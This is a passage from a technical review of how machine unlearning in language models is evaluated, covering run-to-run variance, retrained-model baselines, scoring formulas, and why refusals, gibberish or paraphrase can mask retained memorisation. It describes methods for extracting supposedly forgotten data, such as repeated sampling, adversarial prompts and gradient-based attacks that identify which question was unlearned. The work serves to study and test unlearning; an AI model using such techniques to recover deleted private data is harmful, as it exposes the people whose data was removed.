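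Papers commonly repeat the unlearning run on a single original model, which is cheap but leaves out much of this variation. Write I for the number of original models, J for the number of unlearning runs on each, σ_t for the spread that comes from training the originals, and σ_u for the spread that comes from the unlearning runs. The variance of the average score is

(σ_t² + σ_u²/J) / I

If σ_t is 0.02 and σ_u is 0.01, the average of ten unlearning runs on one original model has a standard deviation of 0.020. One run on each of ten original models lowers that to 0.007. More runs on the single original model could not lower the standard deviation below 0.02.

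*Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) states that its unlearning results come from one training run and that it can't estimate the variation between runs. Its confidence intervals come from resampling the test items. These show how much a result might change with different questions, but not with a model from another training run.

The kind of variation that matters depends on the question. A company that plans to release a particular unlearned model needs to know whether that model's score is too high, even if other runs would have scored lower. Someone who recommends an unlearning method needs results from several original models, because one high score could be due to chance.

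DUSK (Jeung et al.) reports only one value for the retrained model, so we don't know how much the scores of retrained models vary. NPO and RMU exceed that value by nearly 0.05, which would be more than two standard deviations if the standard deviation were 0.02, but less than one if it were 0.06. The case for residual memorisation is convincing because the same two models also lead the retrained model by 38 and 50 points on facts found only in the forget set, which ordinary variation between training runs is unlikely to explain.

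Models also vary with the order in which they learned their data, and Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, use this to question the retrained model as a target for unlearning. Their theorem concerns linear regression with more weights than the data can determine. Two models learn the same two datasets in opposite orders and end up with slightly different weights. Both then unlearn the same forget set by gradient ascent. Each step multiplies the difference between their weights, along the directions of the forget set's examples, by a factor greater than one. If the factor were 1.1, the difference along those directions would be about 117 times as large after 50 steps. After enough steps, the two models' predictions are too far apart for both to be close to those of the same retrained model.

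Yu and colleagues looked for the same effect in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one on four datasets in sequence and moved only the safety dataset, which taught the model to refuse certain requests, from first place to fourth. Then they used gradient ascent, NPO or a variant of NPO to make the model forget the refusals. In the smallest Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 7.9 when the safety data came first but only 0.18 when it came last. The most recently learned data was forgotten most slowly in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method.

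Wherever the safety dataset came in training, removing it leaves the other three datasets in the same order, so all four versions of a model should have the same retrained model as their reference. Yet the same unlearning method could leave one version scoring well above that reference and another scoring close to it. Yu and colleagues conclude that equivalence to a retrained model is an ill-posed goal for methods that use only the forget set. This is a good reason to doubt that such methods can guarantee a match with the retrained model. It seems a weaker reason to stop comparing unlearned models with retrained ones, because a developer who knows the training history can still make that comparison for a particular model. The results also mean that a finding about one original model may not hold for another trained on the same data in a different order.

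### Why a low score is weaker evidence

A score outside the range of retrained models, whether above or below, suggests that the unlearned model is not equivalent to a retrained one. Only a score above the range suggests that the model still contains the content of the forget set. A score below it does not suggest that the content has been removed, because a model's output can be made less similar to a text in many ways without removing what the model learned, such as by having it refuse to answer.

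Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that a model still holds the text it was meant to forget. Retrained models score above some threshold 2% of the time. Models that still hold the text score above it only 40% of the time, because unlearning methods often keep the text out of the output. If the score is above the threshold, the probability that the model still holds the text rises from 50% to 95%. If it isn't, the probability only falls to 38%. The better a method is at hiding the text, the smaller this drop. If only 5% of the models that still hold the text scored above the threshold, a lower score would leave the probability at 49%.

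An unlearned model can have a cosine close to the retrained model's and still retain much more of the forget set. DUSK's task-vector model has a cosine of 0.761, the closest of any unlearned model's to the retrained model's 0.781. But it scores 35.3 on the facts that only the forget set contains, nearly seven times the retrained model's score.

An unlearned model's average score can also match the baseline only because a few recited answers offset many scores of zero. Plots of individual scores, like those in *EASE*, would reveal those recited answers.

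Successful removal does not explain scores far below the baseline. The retrained model never saw the forget document and scored 0.78, so TAU's 0.32 can't be the ordinary result of never having seen it. The table suggests that general damage is part of the explanation. TAU has the lowest score on facts found only in the retain set, and its score on facts found in all five documents fell to 33.5, compared with 98.3 for the retrained model. A model that has lost so much of what it should know will write poor continuations about these professors whether or not it has forgotten the twelve in question.

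### Progress past the target

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, build the comparison with a retrained model into a single figure, the Forget Score. For each measure m on the forget set, they calculate how far unlearning has moved the model from the original towards the retrained one:

progress = |m(unlearned) − m(original)| / |m(retrained) − m(original)|

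A value of 0 means that unlearning did not change the score, and 1 means that it changed the score by exactly as much as retraining would. For the DUSK cosines, the distance between the original and retrained models is 0.911 − 0.781 = 0.130, or 0.1295 before rounding.

| Method | Change in cosine from the original | Progress | Progress after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.082 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
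| Task vector | 0.150 | 1.16 | 1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.284 | 2.19 | 1 |
| TAU | 0.591 | 4.56 | 1 |

An unlearned model that overshoots the retrained model gets a value above 1. TAU moved more than four and a half times as far as it should have. Tang and Khanna clip such values at 1, so the last three methods in the table all get a perfect score, and a close match can no longer be distinguished from a large overshoot.

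They then combine the measures with a harmonic mean. For TAU, progress on the facts found only in the forget set is (83.8 − 27.5)/(83.8 − 5.2), or 0.72. Combining this with the clipped cosine value of 1 gives 0.83. NPO scores 0.52 on the facts and 0.63 on the cosine, which combine to 0.57. TAU did remove more of the facts, but part of its lead comes from scoring 1 on the cosine, even though its cosine is much further from the retrained model's than NPO's is.

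Because the formula uses absolute values, it can also count movement away from the target as progress. If unlearning raised the cosine from 0.911 to 0.99, the formula would give a progress of 0.61. Removing the absolute values would make this result negative, and removing the clipping would keep overshoot visible. An error in the baseline also affects the progress score. If another retrained model had scored 0.02 higher, NPO's progress would be 0.75 instead of 0.63.

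Tang and Khanna's own results include perfect Forget Scores that other evidence contradicts. They tested PDU, which treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem, on the Harry Potter books from MUSE. The unlearned model had a Forget Score of 1.0, and its continuations had almost no overlap with the books' real wording. However, a measure based on membership inference (guessing from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data) was −36. A value of 0 would match the retrained model, and negative values indicate under-unlearning. Their own method pushes the model's internal representations of the forget set away from those of the retain set. When they added it to gradient ascent with retain training, the Forget Score on the books was also 1.0, and the membership measure was −57.

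Tang and Khanna report this measure separately, so a careful reader can see the conflict. They also write that their method "can outperform retrained models in forgetting". If the aim is to remove only the influence of the forget set, the retrained model is the target, and scoring above it is also an error.

The formula also requires a retrained model. They had none for their test on hazardous knowledge about computer security, so they used 0.25, the accuracy of random guessing on questions with four options. A model trained without the hazardous texts could probably answer some of these questions from ordinary programming manuals, so its accuracy may be higher than 0.25. In that case, an unlearned model that reached 0.25 would have overshot by scoring below the retrained model.

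## How can the score fall to zero while the text is still memorised?

To compute a cosine score on a forget set, an evaluator chooses questions, takes one answer from the model to each, uses an encoder to compare each answer with a reference, and averages the results. Any of these steps can miss a memorised text. Much of the evidence comes from studies that used ROUGE-L or another measure, and cosine similarity would have done better in some of their cases but not in others.

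### Broken answers and refusals

The easiest way for a model to score near zero is to stop producing sensible text. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make a small Llama model forget the largest TOFU forget set. When they asked what an invented author's parents did for a living, the model just repeated the word "always". ROUGE-L, the probability of the true answer and their version of the truth ratio were all 0.00. They don't report cosine similarity, but it would almost certainly be low, since random character strings scored only 0.09 in Yuan and colleagues' test.

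Xu, Zhao and colleagues (*ReLearn*, 2025) found the same pattern on questions about fictional people's private details. They trained Llama-2-7B to unlearn part of this material and had GPT-4o rate the fluency of its answers from 1 to 5.

| Model | ROUGE-L, forget set | ROUGE-L, retain set | Fluency, forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.99 | 4.90 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.01 |
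| NPO, retain training | 0.04 | 0.49 | 1.12 |
| ReLearn | 0.30 | 0.69 | 4.94 |

Gradient ascent had the lowest score on the forget set, but it also ruined the model's answers on the retain set. As with TAU on DUSK, this general damage could explain the low score even if the text is still memorised.

Two other measures in the study failed to separate forgetting from damage. Xu and colleagues' Knowledge Forgetting Rate counts an answer as forgotten if it contains too few of the reference's key names and terms or contradicts the reference. Meaningless repetition meets the first condition, so gradient ascent gets a perfect 1.00. Perplexity, often used to check fluency, is low when each word of a text is easy to predict. But a word repeated a hundred times is very easy to predict, and gradient ascent's perplexity of 1.33 was much better than the original model's 8.60.

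Xu and colleagues' ReLearn method trains the model on fluent but deliberately vague replacement answers, such as that fans can contact someone "through conventional electronic communication channels". This keeps the model usable, and its higher ROUGE-L score probably comes in part from the ordinary words that any sensible answer shares with the reference. But a vague answer is not much better evidence of removal than gibberish, because a model can learn to give vague answers without losing the real ones.

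Refusals also push the score towards zero, even when the model still gives the true answers a high probability, as in Yuan and colleagues' test. If nine tenths of the answers are refusals, the average cosine mostly measures how little "I don't know" resembles the reference answers. An evaluator who has only the generated text can at least count refusals and broken answers separately from fluent wrong ones.

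### The fact without the wording

Sensitive information can be much shorter than the sentence that contains it. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the question is how fans can contact a woman called Priya Gupta, and the sensitive part of the answer is her email address. Suppose the true answer is "Fans can reach Priya Gupta by sending an email to priya.gupta@delhimail.in", and the model replies with only the address. If ROUGE-L treats the address as one word, the reply matches one word out of eleven, so the recall is 0.09. If the model leaves out the dot between the names, the recall is 0, although a determined reader could soon work out the right address.

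The cosine would probably be well above zero here, because the address contains the woman's name and both texts are about email. But a wrong address at the same provider might score almost as high.

Li and colleagues found a similar case after unlearning with NPO. They asked the model which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes her books in. The reference answer was that she "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience", and the unlearned model replied, "She mainly writes in English." ROUGE-L fell from 1.00 to 0.20, and the probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06. Both drops suggest substantial forgetting, yet the reply is correct. A cosine score would probably be much higher, since the reply is a fair summary of the reference.

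This example shows that a correct answer can get a low ROUGE-L score. It is weaker evidence that the model remembered the author, because English is an easy guess for someone who writes for a global audience. A retrained model might well have given the same reply.

Li and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why unlearning would produce paraphrases, which they call the squeezing effect. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, so lowering one raises others. Suppose the original model gives the exact training answer a probability of 0.90, correct paraphrases 0.06 and everything else 0.04, and an unlearning method cuts the exact answer to 0.01. If the other answers share the freed probability in proportion to what they already had, the paraphrases rise from 0.06 to 0.59. The model now rarely repeats the original sentence but still gives a correct answer about three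 times in five. Li and colleagues propose penalising the model's own most confident answers as well as the original one.

A wrong answer can have almost as high a cosine as a correct one. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) reports a cosine of 0.826 for an answer that said an author writes fantasy when the true answer was historical fiction, and 0.868 for an answer that correctly described an author's gender identity but added an unrelated remark. These answers are to different questions, so the gap of 0.04 is not a fair estimate of how much correctness changes the score. Still, a threshold that counts both as leaks is of little use for single facts. Paraphrase alone is therefore more likely to produce a misleadingly low ROUGE-L score than a cosine near zero.

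### A few recitations in a low average

A model that recites a few passages can even have a lower average than a retrained model. Imagine a forget set of 400 passages. The unlearned model scores 0.02 on 396 of them and 0.98 on the other four, which it recites almost word for word. Its average is

(396 × 0.02 + 4 × 0.98) / 400 ≈ 0.03

A retrained model that scores 0.05 on every passage has a higher average than the unlearned model, although it recites none of them. Anyone who compared only the averages would conclude that the unlearned model had forgotten more than enough of the text.

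The median and the 95th percentile (the score that 95% of passages do not exceed) are both 0.02, so neither shows that the model recited four passages. Those four are exactly 1% of the passages, so the 99th percentile could be reported as either 0.02 or 0.98, depending on the convention used to calculate it. The maximum is 0.98 under any convention. A useful report would therefore give the maximum, a very high percentile and the number of passages that score above some fixed level, such as 0.9.

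These figures also need to be compared with those from a retrained model. The maximum tends to rise with the number of passages, because each one adds another chance of an accidental match. A passage that consists of a common formula or a famous quotation may also score high for any model. In the example, the retrained model's maximum is 0.05, so chance is unlikely to explain four scores of 0.98.

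It also matters whether the passages concern the same person. If all four do, unlearning has failed badly for that person, even if the average result is good. TOFU has 20 questions for each author, so an evaluator could easily report the worst author as well as the worst question.

### One answer out of many possible answers

Most tests of unlearning use greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most probable token at each step. Chatbots usually sample from the probabilities instead, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Suppose a model refuses a question 99% of the time and outputs the memorised text 1% of the time. Its greedy answer will normally be the refusal, so the score will be near zero. But if someone asks 200 times, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

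Reisizadeh and colleagues built their measure, leak@k, around this problem. It is the expected score of the most revealing answer among k samples. They draw 200 answers to each question, score them all and calculate how high the maximum would be in an average group of k. If the score for each answer is simply 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise, and c of the 200 answers leak, the estimate for that question is

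leak@k = 1 − C(200 − c, k) / C(200, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If two answers out of 200 leak, leak@1 is 0.01 and leak@128 is 0.87. Using all 200 answers makes the estimate more stable than drawing a single group of 128 and taking its maximum.

The formula also works with continuous scores such as the cosine, but Reisizadeh and colleagues advise against using it on TOFU because the cosine is so high for wrong answers like the fantasy one. They use an entailment classifier instead. Their main test uses the 400 questions in the largest TOFU forget set and a Llama model with about a billion parameters. The table below also includes their results for greedy decoding.

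| Model | Greedy answer | leak@1 | leak@16 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.343 | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.295 | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.190 | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.095 | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| **Retrained** | **0.083** | **0.169** | **0.447** | **0.622** |

With 128 samples, the NPO model gives at least one correct answer to about three quarters of the questions. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that nearly all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting, but the retrained model's results make that conclusion look too strong. The retrained model never saw the forget set, yet its score rises by 0.45 between one sample and 128, compared with 0.54 for NPO. It can make many different guesses in 128 attempts, and some questions have few plausible answers. The classifier's occasional mistakes also accumulate,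 because a single false alarm among the 128 answers counts as a leak.

The better evidence for residual memorisation is NPO's lead over the retrained model, which was 0.11 with greedy decoding and 0.12 at 128 samples. BLUR-NPO, a variant designed to balance forgetting against protecting other knowledge, scored slightly above the retrained model with greedy decoding but below it at 128 samples. Repeated sampling thus produced many more correct answers but did not make it much clearer which models remembered the forget set.

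Individual answers can be more revealing. One question asks for the full name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a particular day, and the correct answer is Moshe Ben-David. Under cautious sampling, the most revealing of the NPO model's 128 answers was "Amos Golan", as it was for the retrained model. Under freer sampling, the NPO model produced "Moshe Ben-David", while the retrained model's most revealing answer was still "Amos Golan". A full name is hard to guess, so this looks like a remnant of training. But a correct answer isn't always a remnant. When Reisizadeh and colleagues asked models trained on MUSE's news articles which number would replace a Polish bus route called 666, even the retrained model produced the right answer, 669, within 64 attempts.

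Averages over samples can hide these changes too. The NPO model answered 19.0% of the questions correctly with greedy decoding, and 20.5% of its sampled answers were correct. These figures are close because two changes nearly cancelled out. With sampling, the share of correct answers rose from 0 to 10.7% on the questions that had looked safe under greedy decoding, and fell from 100% to 62.4% on the questions the model had answered correctly.

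Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 500 answers from an unlearned model to a news question about the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland, which was £45.50. In the answers that leaked the price, the model gave the digit 4 an average probability of only 0.18 after the pound sign. Once it had written nearly the whole price, it gave the final zero a probability of 0.86. Unlearning had made the start of the answer unlikely but left much of the rest in place, so the model could still produce the price when sampling happened to pick the right first digit.

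The risk depends on how the model samples. Temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less probable, and top-p restricts the choice to the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p. With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU hardly rose with more samples, even at a temperature of 1, because the model was usually choosing among very few tokens. A company could use such a setting in its own chatbot, but if it releases the weights, anyone can change the setting.

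Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose an unlearning method, RULE, which repeatedly samples answers, adds the leaking ones to the forget set and unlearns again. Its leak@128 was only 0.041, which they count as a success because they want the answers never to appear. But the retrained model scored 0.622, so RULE over-unlearned by a wide margin, and its low score isn't evidence that the underlying information has gone. Taking more samples also doesn't help when a model's output is broken. On dangerous biology questions, their NPO model produced gibberish and showed no leakage at any number of samples.

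Sampling takes little computing time for small models. Reisizadeh and colleagues produced 80,000 answers for TOFU in ten minutes and scored them in another thirty, so computing time is a weak reason to rely on one greedy answer.

### Questions that the test leaves out

An evaluator who samples many answers to each question may still ask too few questions. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured how much of each MUSE forget set is covered by its 100 questions. They used a language model to extract facts as triples, such as "Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School", and obtained 41,123 facts from the Harry Potter books and 24,763 from the news articles. MUSE's questions mentioned both the subject and the object of only 7.1% of the book facts and 0.8% of the news facts.

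Their system, LUCID, first removes any fact that also appears in the retain set, then writes about four questions for each remaining one. The result was 111,855 questions on the books and 69,609 on the news. Here is how many of the book questions each model answered with every word of the reference in order:

| Model | MUSE's 100 questions | LUCID's 111,855 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 4,729 |
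| Gradient ascent, drift penalty | 6 | 3,490 |
| NPO, drift penalty | 4 | 3,447 |
| NPO, retain training | 0 | 1,435 |

Jiang and colleagues stress how many more cases they found, but they asked over a thousand times as many questions. The original model answered 25% of MUSE's questions correctly by this standard and 4% of LUCID's. The share of correct answers that survived unlearning is more informative. Gradient ascent seemed to have removed about three quarters of the correct answers to MUSE's questions (from 25 to 6), but it removed about one quarter of those to LUCID's. NPO with retain training answered none of MUSE's questions correctly but still answered 1,435 of LUCID's.

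We can't tell how many of these answers come from residual memorisation, because the results don't include a retrained model, which could also answer some questions about the books. Some shared facts probably also survived LUCID's filter, which removes only triples that match exactly. On the news articles, the filter reduced the number of questions by 45% and correct answers from unlearned models by more than 70%. The questions are imperfect too. In a manual check of 100 passages from the books, 61% of the extracted facts were accurate, and 84% of the generated answers agreed with the text.

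Even asking the model about every fact in the text would miss what it can infer from other facts. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, tested this with facts from YAGO3-10, a database drawn mainly from Wikipedia. They chose 200 facts that each of two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, already knew, and applied several unlearning methods. They then asked each model about related facts, following chains of up to three steps, with "Yes", "No" and "Unknown" as the possible answers. They put the related facts that the model answered "Yes" to with enough confidence into a small network, and another language model rated from 0 to 5 how well someone could infer the forgotten fact from that network.

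One of the forgotten facts was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. After unlearning, the model's confidence in this fact was below the threshold. But its confidence remained high that the firm is known for its work with Brookfield Office Properties, and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge could infer the original fact from these two, though the inference is plausible rather than certain.

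In most of the comparisons, including related facts lowered the measured effectiveness of unlearning by at least 20%. For example, combining gradient ascent with retain training seemed to reduce Qwen's knowledge of the target facts by 70% when the evaluation covered only those facts, and by 53% when it also included related ones. Some of the larger percentage drops mean little because the method had hardly worked to begin with. The judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students on 50 test cases.

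Whether an inferable fact counts as a failure to forget depends on the forget set. If a person asks a company to delete one article, a model retrained without it would still know the related facts from other sources and could draw the same conclusion. Wei and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a strong adversary should be unable to recover the fact at all. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) uses a similar definition and treats a chain of facts as only as strong as its least certain link. A developer could then block an inference by weakening one link in every chain that leads to it, but this may damage facts that the model is supposed to keep.

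Most tests also leave out other languages. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, drew on their earlier study of translated versions of TOFU. They unlearned 20 authors from Llama 3 in English by identifying a task-specific part of the weights and subtracting it. They judged success by TOFU's statistical comparison with a retrained model, where a p-value above 0.1 counts as a pass. The model passed in English (p = 0.257), in Spanish, in Italian and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, but failed in Hindi script (p = 0.040). When they unlearned the same authors in Hindi script instead, the model passed in Hindi and failed in English (p = 0.002).

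These p-values show that the model's relative preference for true and false answers still differed detectably from a retrained model's, but not that the model would state the forgotten facts in the other language. The model's general performance in Hindi was also weaker, and Lizzo and Heck tested only one unlearning method across languages. Even so, an evaluator who asked only in English would have missed the difference. An encoder trained mainly on English may also give a correct Hindi answer a low cosine similarity to an English reference, so the evaluator would need a multilingual encoder or a reference in the answer's language.

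Deliberate attempts to extract the information can reveal even more. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) found that methods with a TOFU forget quality above 0.91 still leaked information in 72.8% to 84.3% of responses to adversarial prompts, compared with 87.5% for the unprotected model. However, they used only 40 questions, and their automatic judge agreed with people in just seven of ten checked cases.

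## What do the model's probabilities show that its generated text does not?

More samples and questions reveal more of what a model can write, but an evaluator who has the supposedly forgotten text can check the model's predictions of it directly. The evaluator gives the model the true text up to some point, records the probability of the actual next token, and repeats this at every position. During generation, each token the model produces becomes part of the input for the next, so one changed token early on can take the output away from the memorised text, even if the model would have predicted the rest correctly from the true text.

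### One changed token

Suppose a model has memorised "Under the blue flowerpot" as the answer to a question about a spare key, and each word is one token. An unlearning method then teaches the model to begin its answer with a refusal and changes little else.

| True answer so far | Next true word | Its probability | Most probable word |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | Under | 0.01 | I |
| Under | the | 0.97 | the |
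| Under the | blue | 0.90 | blue |
| Under the blue | flowerpot | 0.95 | flowerpot |

The model's greedy answer, "I don't know", shares no words with the true answer, so ROUGE-L is 0 and the cosine score is probably low too. But the model still predicts three of the true answer's four words correctly when given the words before them. Anyone who started the answer with "Under" would learn where the key is.

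The probability of the whole answer is 0.01 × 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.008. Nearly all of the fall comes from one word, so it helps to look at the tokens separately, because the total alone looks like thorough forgetting. The driving-test price that Reisizadeh and colleagues extracted by repeated sampling had a similar pattern, with an unlikely first digit and a likely ending.

### Counting correct predictions

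Exact memorisation is the share of tokens in the forgotten text that a model predicts correctly when given the true text before them. A prediction is correct if the true token is the most probable one. In the flowerpot example, the score is 3/4.

*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) illustrates exact memorisation with nine tokens from a TOFU answer, which says that an author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The original model predicts all nine. After unlearning, it misses "florist", "game" and "developer", so the score falls only to 6/9, or 0.67, even though the model no longer predicts either occupation. The tokens it still predicts include "was" and "a", which a model can get right without having memorised the answer.

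To allow for such guesses, Shkabrii and colleagues calculate how often the model's predictions would match tokens drawn at random from the forget set:

baseline = Σ Pr(predicted token = v) · Pr(true token = v), summed over all tokens v

On TOFU this baseline is only about 0.01, because a randomly drawn token ignores context. Any model that knows English can predict "was" after "her father" much more often than one time in a hundred, so a retrained model should score well above 0.01. An evaluator still needs the retrained model's score to judge whether a score of 0.3 is too high.

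Their unlearning method, PINT, aims to make the model's final activations on the forget set statistically independent of the tokens that follow. It measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which is zero exactly when two variables are independent. The model computes its prediction from these activations. If they contain no information about the next token, the prediction can be right only by chance, and exact memorisation equals the baseline. Shkabrii and colleagues prove a more general version of this:

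exact memorisation − baseline ≤ C · √HSIC

The factor C measures how sharply the model's predictions vary between similar activations. It could rise while HSIC falls, so a low HSIC alone doesn't guarantee a low score. But the evaluator can calculate both for any model. In tests on models with up to 7 billion parameters, the product of the two was always lower after unlearning than before. As the method's strength increased, exact memorisation fell along with the product, and memorisation approached zero on TOFU and the Harry Potter books at the strongest settings.

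Retraining would not produce a score near zero, for the same reason that the baseline is too low. The generated answers also suggest over-unlearning at these settings, since the unlearned model gave mostly empty answers on TOFU. At a moderate strength on the smallest TOFU forget set, its ROUGE-L recall was 0.417, very close to the retrained model's 0.408. It replaced the florist and the game developer with an actor and a professor of literature, while the retrained model made up a doctor and a military officer. This is much better evidence of forgetting than an empty answer, though it is only one example.

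Like ROUGE-L, exact memorisation can miss a model that paraphrases the text, and the bound does not rule this out.

### Was the text in the training data?

Membership inference is less direct. Training lowers the loss, so an unusually low loss on a text suggests that it was in the training data. But some texts are easier to predict than others, so the test needs similar texts that the model was not trained on for comparison. In MUSE, Lee and colleagues compare the forget set with such a holdout set. They use Min-K% Prob, which uses only the least probable tokens of each text, where an unfamiliar text is most likely to stand out.

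The AUC (area under the curve) summarises the comparison. Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen text from the forget set looks less familiar to the model than a randomly chosen holdout text. An AUC of 0.5 means that neither set tends to look more familiar. For the news articles, the original model's AUC is almost 0, because nearly every forget-set article looks more familiar than nearly every holdout article. The retrained model's AUC is 0.47 rather than exactly 0.5, possibly because the two sets of articles differ slightly for reasons unrelated to training.

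The privacy-leakage score expresses the unlearned model's AUC relative to the retrained model's:

privacy leakage = (AUC(unlearned) − AUC(retrained)) / AUC(retrained)

A score of 0 matches retraining, a negative score indicates under-unlearning, and a positive score indicates over-unlearning. Lee and colleagues report the score as a percentage and accept values between −5 and 5. The table lists it beside their two ROUGE-L scores for the forget set.

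| Dataset and model | Wording | Facts | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 |
| News, gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| News, NPO with retain training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8 |
| News, NPO with drift penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 |
| **News, retrained** | **20.8** | **33.1** | **0.0** |
| Books, original | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 |
| Books, gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | −25.0 |
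| Books, NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | −24.3 |
| **Books, retrained** | **14.3** | **28.9** | **0.0** |

On the Harry Potter books, gradient ascent and NPO reduced both overlap scores to zero, yet the membership test still detected the books. The two models were badly damaged and also scored zero on questions about the retain set, but the test still showed a larger difference in familiarity between the novels and the holdout texts than it did for the retrained model. Zero overlap therefore doesn't mean that a model treats the text like one it has never seen.

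A leakage score near zero can also mislead, as the news results show. Gradient ascent scored 5.2, very close to the accepted range, but it had ruined the model. If a damaged model gives every article an equally tiny probability, the test can't distinguish the forget set from the holdout set, even if the model still retains information about the forget set. The leakage score is therefore informative only for a model that still works on other texts.

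NPO with retain training has a leakage score of 105.8, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.97. The model's probabilities therefore made the articles it was trained to forget look far less familiar than articles it had never seen, even though it could still answer questions about most of their facts.

The sign of the leakage score depends on how the AUC is defined. Papers on membership inference usually define it the other way round, so that 1 means perfect detection of the training texts. With that definition, the original model's −99.8 on the news articles would become about +89, and NPO's 105.8 would become about −94. The easiest way to tell which definition a table uses is to look at the original model's score, since that model has not unlearned anything. Labels within a single table can also conflict. Lee and colleagues label one method's score of 109.6 on the news articles as under-unlearning,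 which contradicts their own definition, but label its score of 56.5 on the books as over-unlearning.

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) found that membership tests were good at detecting whether a model had been trained on the target information but unreliable after the model's weights had been rounded to lower precision.

### Deletion can leave its own trace

An unusually low probability is a privacy problem because it can reveal that someone asked for a text to be deleted. Lee and colleagues give the example of a hospital that removes a patient's record from a model that diagnoses a disease. If an outsider can tell that the record was once in the training data, they can link the patient to the disease without recovering any of the record's contents. An unusually low probability for the record reveals this as well as an unusually high one does.

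This makes "the lower the better" a poor rule for probabilities as well as for cosine scores. When Dorna and colleagues compared unlearning methods on TOFU, gradient ascent with retain training scored best for removing memorised content, at 0.97 out of 1, but only 0.003 for privacy, which was based on four membership tests. The retrained model scored 0.31 for removal and 1.00 for privacy.

In *FUMA*, Mou, Deepak and colleagues tested whether an attacker could identify which question a model had unlearned. In most tests, they made a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model forget a single question and its answer, then gave the attacker five candidate questions without their answers. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

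| What the attacker uses | Correct first guesses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's reading of the model's answers | 22.5% |
| Loss on the question | 19.8% |
| Lowest loss over several generated answers | 22.7% |
| Size of the gradient | 40.5% |
| Gradient in the adapter compared with the other weights | 99.0% |

These figures are for candidates drawn from many topics. The attacker could learn almost nothing from the text of the answers or from the loss. This doesn't contradict the MUSE results, because the MUSE evaluator had the full forgotten texts, while this attacker had only the questions. The gradients were far more informative. Mou and colleagues used them to find the unlearned question among 2,878 possibilities for 90% of 30 models trained to forget facts about public figures.

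The near-perfect result depends on a particular training set-up. The unlearning method changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model, and trained it on the one pair for 600 passes. The attacker compared the gradient in the adapter with the gradient elsewhere. If a company merged the adapter into the other weights before releasing the model, the attacker could no longer make this comparison in the same form. Shorter training would probably leave a weaker trace. The experiment still shows that a deletion can be easy to detect from the weights even when the model's answers barely reveal it.

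Developers can plant another kind of trace before training. Shkabrii and colleagues used a model whose developers had added random noise to the numerical inputs of some training sequences and recorded the noise. The direction of the gradient is unrelated to noise the model never encountered, but training on a noisy sequence tends to align the gradient with that sequence's noise. Because the evaluator knows what result to expect from a model trained without the noise, this test doesn't require retraining.

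The researchers tried to remove the influence of 48 noise sequences from a model with 2.7 billion parameters. PINT made the noise undetectable while keeping 91% of the model's usefulness, compared with at most 63% for the other methods. With only 48 sequences, though, the detectability score would have a standard deviation of about 0.08 from chance alone, on a scale where 1 is perfect detection, so the test could miss a faint trace. It also can't be used on a text that nobody marked beforehand.

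### Reading the loss on altered texts

A model's loss on the exact text may indicate little about its behaviour on slightly different versions. In *REMIND*, Cohen, Nemcovesky and Mendelson (2025) therefore measure how the loss changes when they alter some of the words. For each text they make 15 variants, in which each token has a 30% chance of being swapped for one of its 20 nearest neighbours by cosine similarity between token embeddings. They calculate 14 features from the losses and token distances, such as the average loss, its variance and the difference between the original text and its variants.

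A classifier uses these features to sort texts into retained, forgotten and never seen. Cohen and colleagues trained it on up to 1,000 labelled examples per benchmark and tested it on Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B and Zephyr-7B, with texts from MUSE, TOFU and WMDP. Changing a few words tended to affect the loss less for forgotten texts than for the other two groups.

| Method | AUC, original texts | AUC, rephrased texts |
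|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 62.2 | 58.4 |
| REMIND, random forest | 82.8 | 74.3 |
| REMIND, logistic regression | 82.2 | 75.2 |

These are averages over all three groups, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. For picking out the forgotten texts alone, ROUGE-L scored 53.8, barely better than chance, while the two versions of REMIND scored 80.6 and 77.8. Cohen and colleagues didn't test a cosine score, which might have done somewhat better than ROUGE-L on the rephrased texts.

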